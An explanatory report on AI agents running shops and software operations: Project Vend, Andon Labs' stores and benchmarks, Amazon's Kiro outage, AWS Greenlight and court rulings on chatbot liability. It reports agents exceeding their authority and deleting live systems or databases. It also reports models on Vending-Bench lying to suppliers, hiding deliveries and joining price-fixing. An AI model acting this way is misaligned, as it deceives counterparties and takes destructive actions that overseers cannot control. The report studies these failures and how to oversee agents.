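Claudius remained easy to mislead. It and its supervisor were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security guard, which it had no authority to do, for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, after a vote meant only to choose the supervising agent's name.

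Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test both versions of the system in their newsroom. Futurism says the shop there started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

### Procedure or a better model?

Anthropic changed the model, the instructions, the tools and the supervision over the same few months, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. Anthropic says that its employees, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would have reduced discounts even if Claudius had stayed the same.

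Separating the effects would take four versions of the shop, running at the same time with similar customers. Suppose they made these weekly profits:

| | No required check | Required check |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | −$50 | $20 |
| Newer model | $10 | $40 |

The check alone would add $70 to the older model's result, and the newer model alone would add $60. Together they would add only $90, because they prevent some of the same mistakes. So even with perfect data, the improvement might not divide neatly between the procedure and the model.

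Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* provides better evidence of what changing only the model can do. In it, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the site, finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

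In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported an average of $10,537 for xAI's Grok 4.7, compared with $35 for the earlier Grok 4.3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Every model gets the same task, so most of these differences come from the models. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000.

A newer model is not always better. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, while its predecessor, Opus 5, made $11,182, though the gap of about $1,950 is slightly smaller than the margin of $2,094 that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5's average. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 and Astra made $1,087 more, but Astra cost $810 to run for the simulated year, compared with $104 for Sol. After those fees, Astra's lead is $381.

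Scores on the benchmark depend mainly on finding good suppliers, bargaining and staying organised for a year, and it does not include customers who invent elections to get free snacks. Better models probably explain much of Claudius's improvement at sourcing, while requiring research and displaying costs directly addressed the cause of the below-cost sales. Neither ended the leniency. The supervising agent ran on a newer model than the original Claudius and still approved eight or nine requests out of ten. A firm with a similar agent should add the checks first, because they cost little and do not depend on a vendor releasing anything.

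### Real shops in 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to a full-sized shop, opening Andon Market in San Francisco. It gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the shop has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and two human employees. Luna chose the products, set the prices, interviewed job applicants and planned the shifts.

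etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that about $60,000 of the budget remained after five months. Sales had brought in roughly $20,000, and the AI had cost about the same. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, whereas Claudius had priced its cubes too low.

These figures probably understate the loss. The $40,000 fall in the budget and the $20,000 in sales would cover $60,000 of spending. Five months' rent and the AI bill come to $57,500, which would leave only $2,500 for wages, stock and fittings, so Andon Labs must have paid some costs from outside the budget. Luna's management cannot explain the whole loss, because sales of $4,000 a month would not have covered the rent even if the goods, staff and AI had been free. There was also no similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

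The clearest failure was in managing staff. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna acted. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to look for its own policies and reconsider whether the employee was suitable. People at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). A fixed rule in the rota software, such as a warning after every third late arrival, would have worked from the first month.

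According to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, Luna also approved every request for time off, including some at such short notice that the shop had to close. It offered one worker an advance on her wages through a payment account it did not have. Andon Labs stepped in several times when Luna overlooked employment law.

In practice, the employees held some of the authority. One told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the shop floor unattended (quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). Luna also kept asking him to remove an electrical cover that it had mistaken for a loose coaster.

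Another Andon Labs agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026) reports that it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A reorder rule would not have placed either order, because it only replaces items that someone has decided to stock.

The newest models have not yet done better with real money. In a test that Andon Labs published in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all fifteen lost money. The figures on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page give these averages:

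| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra sold nothing and came first because it spent little, so a rule of doing nothing would have beaten it. Few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours either, so the test is weak evidence of how these businesses would have done over a year.

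### What a deployer cannot reset

Anthropic suspects that many of the failures in Project Vend came from training its models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Nobody has tested this by giving the shop to the same model before and after that training. The simulated vending business does show, however, that models can behave very differently in the same job:

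| Model | Average balance | Conduct that Andon Labs observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six games against competitors |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate deliveries |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing about thirty times |

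Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged roughly the reduced amounts.

Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, says that more ruthless models have made more money in the company's tests, but Astra ranked first in the table without lying. Claude models also do not seem to be simply too nice. Luna excused 27 late arrivals in a real shop, but Claude models bargained dishonestly in the simulation, where the instructions said that only the final bank balance counted. The deployer's instructions and the setting evidently affect a model's conduct a good deal.

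Park describes the limits on such changes as a behavioural feasible set, the range of recommendations that a model can realistically produce after its vendor has trained it. The vendor sets this range, and the deployer's instructions and the user's questions can move the model within it but cannot widen it. Anthropic made Claudius's model but did not retrain it to run a shop, so the company was in much the same position as any other deployer. Park's study leaves out firms that run an open model on their own machines and can therefore retrain it, as Long and colleagues did for the Beer Game.

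Park's measure starts from the probability p that a model picks its preferred option when the wording is neutral. Making the other option equally likely requires a shift of at least

−½ ln[4p(1 − p)].

The formula uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The shift is 0 if the model has no preference, 0.51 if it picks one option 90 per cent of the time, and 1.61 if it does so 99 per cent of the time. A model that almost always gives the same answer is therefore much harder to shift than one that usually does.

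The earlier results from Park's twenty dilemmas fit this pattern. The raw version of Llama 3.1 preferred the cautious option in ten dilemmas, and the trained version in nineteen. Pressure could reverse the trained version's answer in two of the four dilemmas that needed the smallest shift, and in none of the nine that needed the largest. These samples are small, and the formula is only another way of expressing how strong the model's preference was to begin with. Park could not observe how far any vendor's training would let a model move.

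The effect of pressure also depended on the subject of the dilemma. No pressure reversed the answers of GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the trained Llama on physical safety or honesty. When the dilemma concerned harm to outsiders, pressure reversed the majority answer in 78 per cent of cases for GPT, 33 per cent for Llama and 11 per cent for Claude.

One Claude model hardly changed its behaviour under pressure from shareholders, but another, Claudius, gave away a tungsten cube to anyone who asked nicely. This is probably because Park's prompts pushed the model to act against its vendor's training, while Claudius's customers asked for behaviour that its training encouraged. If so, a deployer should test both kinds of pressure. It could send a shop agent fifty discount requests, some polite and some dishonest, and count how many the agent grants with and without an instruction to refuse. It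 should repeat the test after every update, as Park recommends, because the price-fixing ended with the change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Astra is honest but a related model lies.

Where instructions are not enough, the deployer can set a hard limit outside the model, like the budget that restrained the agents in the Beer Game. For example, checkout software could reject any sale below cost, however persuasive the customer was. But such a limit covers only mistakes that somebody has foreseen. A ban on discounts would not have stopped the supervising agent's refunds, and few shopkeepers would foresee the need for a rule about onions.

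## Amazon's cloud outage and the controls that followed

Only snacks and metal cubes were at stake when Claudius made mistakes, but an agent that maintains a company's live software can do far more damage in one step. In December 2025, an AI agent helped cause an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Over the next year, Amazon required more human checks, one of its security engineers argued that such checks soon lose their effect, and AWS launched a product that tests each of an agent's actions against fixed rules.

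### The December 2025 outage

The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that writes software to a specification and can act on its user's behalf. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* reports, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes. It decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set of machines, settings and data that a program runs on. Rebuilding an environment from scratch can be a sensible way to clear a fault in a test system that nobody depends on, but in a live system it cuts customers off until the replacement works.

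The 13-hour interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. It was much less serious than an unrelated AWS failure two months earlier, which took many companies' websites and apps offline for 15 hours.

According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. A senior employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

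### Amazon's reply

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role. A role is a set of permissions for a person or program, and this one was too broad. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

In a fuller statement in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS said that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless its user changes that setting. Amazon also told reporters that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

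The two sides disagree less about the facts than about which facts matter:

| | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the outage | Kiro chose to delete the environment | A role allowed too much |
| Why nothing stopped it | Kiro had its user's permissions, and nobody else had to approve | The engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Part played by AI | Engineers let an agent work without intervention | A coincidence |
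| The other outage | It involved another Amazon AI tool | It happened outside AWS |

Amazon changed its account of the other outage. It first said that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then that no second event had affected AWS at all. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The December outage happened because Kiro chose to delete the environment, the role's permissions allowed it, and the process let one engineer proceed alone. Changing any one of these would have prevented the outage, so Amazon and the newspaper can each truthfully name a cause. In its rebuttal, Amazon did not deny that Kiro chose the deletion, and the newspaper reported the permissions problem.

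Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the outage is true, but it leaves out how likely each tool is to cause one. Suppose that, given too much access, engineers make a disastrous choice once in 10,000 changes and an agent does so once in 1,000. The same misconfigured role would then lead to ten times as many outages when an agent used it, over the same number of changes. If the two rates were equal, it would be fair to call the agent's involvement a "coincidence", but Amazon has published neither rate.

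There is little outside evidence. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a study of 470 proposed code changes in which AI-written code had about 1.7 times as many problems as human code. The study is by CodeRabbit, which sells code review, and it counted flaws in code, not bad decisions about live systems. A remark by Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, is more relevant. *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, in The Next Web, reports his description of agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, become fixated on deleting and recreating it. Brandwine was not discussing the December outage, but if agents tend to make this kind of choice, AI's part in that outage was probably more than a coincidence.

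Nolan describes an accident outside Amazon that also combined a person's configuration mistake with an agent's destructive action. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Because of a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, the agent treated the live site as a duplicate and erased a database holding years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and accepted the blame for letting the agent make and carry out the changes without checks.

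### What each account implies about responsibility

If the cause was user error, whoever set up the role and whoever ran Kiro with it are responsible, and they may be different people. If Kiro's choice was also a cause, the people who built Kiro and the managers who encouraged its use share some of the responsibility. The Financial Times reports that Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked how many did.

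Amazon built and deployed Kiro, so it bears the loss whether the tool or its user was at fault. But Amazon also sells Kiro, and if a customer had the same outage, the label "user error" would leave the customer with the whole loss. Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to prefer that label. The newspaper's sources may have had motives too, since some Amazon employees doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work.

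Neither account makes clear whether Kiro requested approval before deleting the environment, which would help to settle the matter. If it did and the engineer agreed, a person made a bad decision on an agent's advice. If the engineer had turned off such requests, Kiro had real authority over a live system, and nobody considered the deletion before it happened.

After the outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Decoder argues that these measures are hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. That criticism is weak, because peer review also protects against user error. But the change shows that AWS no longer wanted to rely on every role being set up correctly.

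### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not complete purchases or see prices and account details. Amazon attributed the failure to a software deployment error.

The company then called a large group of engineers to a meeting about recent outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure spread widely. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the common factors and mentioned new uses of AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards. Citing the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the note, Fortune (2026) reports that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The note did not specify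 which incidents it covered, so it does not link the six-hour outage to AI.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon concluded that the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had allowed one team's mistake to spread further than it should have.

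Amazon goes too far in saying "unrelated", because the AI tool relied on the old page and turned it into advice. Mercury's first chatbot failed in a similar way when it drew on outdated files. Amazon is right that the engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the page directly, and that better containment would have helped either way. The incident also weakens the case for relying on human oversight, since a person stood between the AI tool and the live system and carried out the bad advice.

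The Financial Times also reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of Amazon's most important retail systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews. If these requirements applied to every change, with or without AI, they could be consistent with Amazon's denial. Whether there was a rule specifically for AI-assisted changes remains in dispute.

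### What sign-off costs

Suppose a proportion q of changes would cause a fault, each fault costs L, and a reviewer catches a proportion d of the harmful changes. If a review costs c in working time and delay, it is worth doing when

qdL > c.

If one change in 100 is harmful, a fault costs $10,000 and a review costs $40, a reviewer must catch more than 40 per cent of the harmful changes for reviews to save more than they cost. A careful reviewer who catches 90 per cent saves an average of $90 per review. A tired one who catches 30 per cent saves only $30, so the company loses an average of $10 per review. If a fault costs only $1,000, even a perfect reviewer saves an average of just $10 per review. A company that sent every AI-assisted change to a senior engineer would pay for many reviews that cost more than they could save.

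Senior engineers' time may also be scarce. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* cites a Financial Times figure of more than 30,000 job cuts at Amazon since October 2025, and quotes a longstanding employee who called the growing workload "untenable". Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the increase in outages. Nolan reports a 2025 survey by the technology company Fastly in which nearly 30 per cent of senior developers and 17 per cent of junior ones said correcting AI output used up most of the time it had saved them.

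A second review can add little protection if the second reviewer relies on the first. If two reviewers each catch 80 per cent of harmful changes and work independently, only 4 per cent get past both. But suppose the second reviewer sees that a colleague has approved the change and looks carefully only a quarter of the time. The second review then catches just a fifth of what the first one missed, and 16 per cent of harmful changes get through, compared with 20 per cent after a single review.

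### Why approval weakens with repetition

In June 2026, Brandwine argued publicly against relying on human approval. *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), an interview for the technology news site The Register, quotes Brandwine as saying that people are "not terribly consistent". Brandwine says that when people have to approve one agent action after another, they do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

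Brandwine compares this to a hospital emergency department, where new staff run to every alarm but gradually stop responding because most alarms are false. Brandwine calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens and the shortcut becomes normal practice. An agent that is usually right encourages the same habit. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a reviewer who approves every request without reading it will seem to be doing well most of the time.

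The argument is plausible, and it matches the economic model in which a better AI system gives the person working with it less reason to pay attention. But Brandwine supports it with experience and analogy, and gives no error rates for reviewers. The classroom experiment on stock ordering is evidence against it, since people who reviewed every order improved on the model's results. Each participant managed only three products, though, so the experiment does not show how well people review their two-hundredth request of the day. A firm could measure this in a test system by adding changes with known faults to the review queue and comparing how many its reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

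Suppose a reviewer receives 200 requests a day, with these results:

| Requests | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| First 50 | 95% |
| Next 50 | 80% |
| Last 100 | 50% |

If harmful requests arrive evenly through the day, the reviewer catches 69 per cent of them. Suppose instead that software picks out the 50 riskiest requests, which include 80 per cent of the harmful ones, and lets the rest through. The reviewer catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests among those 50, or 76 per cent of the total, with a quarter of the work. This improvement depends on how well the software identifies risky requests. If the 50 included less than about 72 per cent of the harmful ones, reviewing everything would catch more.

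AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends this kind of selection. It says people should decide on actions with serious consequences, such as changing valuable live data or moving money, but firms should resist requiring approval for routine ones. It warns that too many requests make approval reflexive and shift liability to people "placed in a position to fail". The peer review that AWS introduced after December is consistent with this advice, because access to live systems can have serious consequences.

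AWS also proposes that agents gain autonomy gradually, much as Google's cooling system moved from advice to control. A firm using agents records what the agent recommended, what the reviewer decided and what happened. If the record is good, the firm moves that type of operation from prior approval to later review, and perhaps eventually to full autonomy. Reviewers who approve everything reflexively would undermine this plan, because the record would show perfect agreement and the agent would gain authority without having been checked. The recorded outcomes can correct this only if harm appears soon enough for someone to connect it with the decision.

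### Responsibility without approval

Brandwine's alternative to constant approval is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the activity log shows that an agent acted on behalf of a particular person. In the December incident, the tool instead worked with its user's permissions. Amazon also limits agents in layers. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and software narrows those permissions to suit the task. Brandwine says agents behave much better when they are told why an action is off limits, for example that it would interrupt a live service, but he does not say how much better.

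The person who deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes Brandwine as saying that if an agent's script causes an outage, "that's still my responsibility". This is reasonable when that person chose the agent's task and permissions, but less so if another team set the permissions too wide or the employer required staff to use the agent. The log would show whose agent it was, but not who could have prevented the mistake.

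Hembree also notes that Amazon benefits commercially if customers stop approving each action, because they can then run many more agents on AWS. That interest is a reason to want evidence that the replacement for those approvals works, though it does not make the argument about human attention wrong.

### How Greenlight checks an agent's actions

AWS released such a replacement, Greenlight, as a preview on 1 December 2026. It turns a company's written policies into logical rules and checks an agent's actions against them. Wheatley (2026) says in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that many users feel human approval defeats the purpose of automation, because agents repeatedly have to wait for people.

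Suppose an airline has an agent that handles refunds, and two written policies. One lets the agent refund up to $500 without approval. The other requires approval for any refund on a non-refundable ticket. Let x be the amount, A mean that a person has approved the refund, and N mean that the ticket is non-refundable. The first policy allows a refund if

x ≤ 500 or A,

and the second allows it if

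(not N) or A.

The first policy allows an unapproved $300 refund on a non-refundable ticket, but the second forbids it. A tester who tried twenty ordinary refunds might never notice the conflict. Automated reasoning, the technique behind Greenlight, uses logic to consider all possible combinations at once, and it can return the $300 refund as a counterexample. The airline might then decide that both conditions must hold. From the combined rule, the software could prove that no refund above $500 can go ahead without approval, whatever the type of ticket.

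According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a language model drafts the rules from material the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and records of what agents have done. Greenlight checks these rules for conflicts and shows which past actions each new rule would have blocked. People approve the rules, and software outside the agent then checks every request to use a tool before the action takes place. For example, the software blocks an unapproved refund of $700, however good the agent's reasons seem.

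This makes each rule a hard limit, whereas the model will only probably follow an instruction in the agent's prompt. In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, AWS vice-president Shawn Bice compares this to chess, where the game determines which moves are possible, regardless of what a prompt says.

Checking each action by itself is not always enough, because some actions are acceptable only in the right order. An airline, for example, may want its agent to confirm a passenger's new seat before cancelling the old one. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* therefore introduces rules that cover sequences of actions.

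Like Google's AI Operator, Greenlight uses fixed rules to limit an adaptable agent. AWS suggests in its article on security principles that specialised agents may eventually replace some of these rules, because they could use context that the rules leave out. AWS would then have to decide what should limit those agents.

### What a 0.1 per cent error rate means over 1,000 steps

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, introduced Greenlight with some arithmetic. ITWeb reports Garman's statement that an error rate of 0.1 per cent over 1,000 steps gives a success rate of about 35 per cent. If each step succeeds with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is

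0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368,

so the more accurate figure is 37 per cent. To complete 90 per cent of such tasks without an error, the agent could make a mistake in only about one step in 9,500.

The calculation assumes that an error in one step does not make errors in the others more likely. That is doubtful for an agent, which carries its mistakes forward. If it misreads the request at the start or relies on an outdated wiki page, many later steps may be wrong for the same reason. Similarly, in the Beer Game experiments, asking a model the same question 100 times did not help when every answer contained the same mistake.

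These three agents all make errors in 0.1 per cent of their steps, or one error per task on average:

| How the errors occur | Tasks with no errors | Average errors in a task that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 37% | 1.6 |
| One task in ten starts with a misunderstanding, and 1% of its steps then fail | 90% | 10 |
| One task in 1,000 fails at every step | 99.9% | 1,000 |

When errors cluster, fewer tasks go wrong, but each failed task contains more errors. Success could also be lower than 37 per cent, because an agent that made exactly one error in every task would have the same error rate and never complete a task perfectly. An error rate of 0.1 per cent is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0 to 99.9 per cent, and a firm needs to measure whole tasks to find its actual success rate.

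Failures can also cluster across tasks. If 100 agents make independent errors, about 63 tasks fail on a typical day, and the firm can employ people to repair them. If all the agents rely on the same faulty page one day in ten, nothing may go wrong for a week and then all 100 fail together. The second pattern causes fewer failures in total, but the firm may not have enough staff to repair 100 at once.

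Garman's figure also depends on every error causing the task to fail. Agents often notice that an action has failed and try again. If an agent corrects nine in ten errors before they cause the task to fail, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.01 per cent and 90 per cent of the tasks succeed, even if errors are independent.

The remaining errors differ greatly in cost. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost $2 each to fix, and the other one deletes a database and costs $50,000. The average error costs about $502. If each task has one error on average, the expected loss per task is also about $502, whether or not the errors are independent. A hard limit that blocks the deletion reduces the expected loss to about $2. The proportion of tasks completed without an error stays close to 37 per cent, because the limit prevents only one error in 100.

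A product like Greenlight could therefore make an agent much safer without making it much better at its job. Garman used a low success rate to explain why customers need Greenlight, but proving that an agent will not break a rule does not show that it will finish the task, because the agent still has to find the right action after the software blocks a wrong one.

### What a proof does not cover

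AWS says Greenlight is accurate enough for firms to trust agents with "even high-stakes tasks", according to TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*. Bice was more careful, telling Computertrends that a proof applies only to the policies and system the customer has specified, and that Greenlight is one tool among several.

The customer's policies can be wrong or incomplete. A rule against deleting live environments would have prevented the December outage, but somebody would have had to write it, just as somebody should have set the role correctly. Greenlight makes some omissions less dangerous because it blocks every tool and network destination the customer has not allowed. But if the customer allows a tool and forgets to restrict what the agent may do with it, the proof will not reveal the missing restriction.

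The logical version of a rule may also differ from the written one. TecnoAndroid's *Amazon Web Services, agenti IA affidabili solo nel 35% dei casi* points out that the proof guarantees that the agent follows the rule as the software translated it, not that the translation is correct. Bice gives the hypothetical example of an airline with a rule against leaving passengers stranded. Somebody has to define "stranded", perhaps as having no confirmed seat within 24 hours. A passenger who spends the night on the airport floor and gets a seat after 23 hours would then not count as stranded.

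A proof also depends on accurate facts. If the airline's records wrongly show that a supervisor approved a $700 refund, the rule will allow the refund.

Under this arrangement, people approve rules instead of individual actions, so they make fewer decisions, but each matters more. A mistaken refund rule affects every refund until someone notices, rather than a single customer. There can also be many rules to approve. LoanLogics, a mortgage-technology company that plans to use Greenlight, wants to check that its agents follow the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. Checking 3,000 drafted rules at ten minutes each would take one person 500 hours, and the reviewer might tire and approve the last few hundred with little scrutiny.

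Greenlight can also infer rules from agents' past actions. This could capture sensible unwritten habits, but also preserve bad ones.

Strict rules also bring back some of the human work. Bice gives the example of an airline that makes 100,000 booking changes a day, where a 1 per cent error rate could strand 1,000 passengers. If the airline's rules blocked 2 per cent of good changes and a person spent three minutes on each, the roughly 2,000 cases would take about 100 hours a day, enough work for twelve or thirteen full-time staff. AWS has not published figures for how often Greenlight blocks legitimate actions or how many incidents it prevents.

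Even with correct rules and accurate records, the agent may choose badly among the actions the rules permit. Suppose a family of four with a newborn has to change flights. The rules require seats together, luggage on the same plane and a fare within a set limit. The agent chooses a flight that meets all three conditions but leaves at 4 a.m. and has two connections, although a direct flight at noon costs only $30 more, also within the limit. The airline could add a rule about departure times, but another family might prefer the early flight because they need to arrive by breakfast. The airline gave the decision to an agent because no fixed rule suits both families, so it still has to find out how well the agent judges what each family needs.

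## Who answers in law for an AI's decision

The best-known ruling on whether a company is liable for what its software tells a customer also involves an airline. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada did not accept claims after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to another page of the site, which gave the correct policy.

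Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for a refund in time and did not get one. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

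Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation. A business must take reasonable care to give customers accurate information, and must compensate a customer who reasonably relies on a careless false statement. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken that care, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02.

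### How far the ruling reaches

No other court has to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision. Steve Hedley, a legal scholar at University College Cork, expected many similar cases but called this one a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It did not explain how the chatbot worked or why it should not be liable, and it relied on contract terms that it never produced. A company that could show careful testing or produce clear terms might do better. The tribunal did not know whether the chatbot used AI or followed a script, but its reasoning would apply to both.

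A German court reached a similar result in May 2026 on stricter grounds. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company, had falsely told a questioner that the company's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that its source texts contained nothing false and that an outside firm had built it. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments in a judgment published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW. It held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct, because the company had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. After the complaint, the company had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist.

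The court compared the chatbot with an older program that assembled contracts from blocks of text written by people. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated that program's output as the operator's conduct. For this purpose, it made no difference whether the software followed rules or generated its own answers.

The German case was about stopping false advertising, so the consumer group did not have to prove carelessness or loss. The court barred Aesthetify from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but the company paid no damages beyond €260 for the group's warning letter. The court left open whether a company is liable for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions, which would matter to a shop whose customers behave like Claudius's. The court also allowed an appeal.

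DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, meaning liable even if they took reasonable care. The German ruling supports this, but Moffatt does not, since the tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision. However, a California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system they developed, modified or used caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault.

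Two other rulings concern companies that offer AI to the general public. In June 2026, a court held that the AI summaries in Google's search results are Google's own content, and that a warning to check them was not enough to avoid liability. ASIS International reports that Google will appeal. In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled for the developer of a chatbot that gave a user the wrong location for a university campus and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court decided that the promise did not express any legal intent of the developer (Li, 2026, *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*). The decision is little help to an ordinary deployer such as an airline, because customers expect an airline to know its own refund policy, whereas they would not expect a software developer to bet on the location of a campus.

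### Deals that no person reviewed

These cases are about false statements, but an AI system can also commit a company to a deal. Every state except New York has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which applies when both sides have agreed to deal electronically. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person's review. Under section 14, such a program can form a contract with a person or with another such program. Two programs can do so even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the resulting terms. New York has its own law on electronic signatures, and a federal statute supports such contracts nationwide.

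Suppose a freight broker will receive $2,000 from a shipper for a load that most carriers would haul for $1,700. The broker's AI agent accepts a carrier's offer to haul it for $2,600. The broker cannot escape the contract just because no employee saw it, so instead of earning $300 it loses $600.

Section 14 leaves the contract's terms and validity to ordinary contract law, which sometimes releases a party that has made a mistake. Whether it would do so here depends on what went wrong:

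| What happened | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent misjudged the market | The broker must pay, because a bad judgement is not a legal mistake |
| The agent misread the distance, and the carrier had no reason to notice | The broker probably must pay, unless enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair |
| The agent accepted $26,000 instead of $2,600 | The broker can probably cancel, because the carrier should have seen that something was wrong |

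Even in the last case, the carrier could argue that the broker accepted the risk of such errors when it let software make deals unchecked. The Act gives a person who mistypes an order on a website a limited right to cancel, but it gives no such right to a company whose software makes the error.

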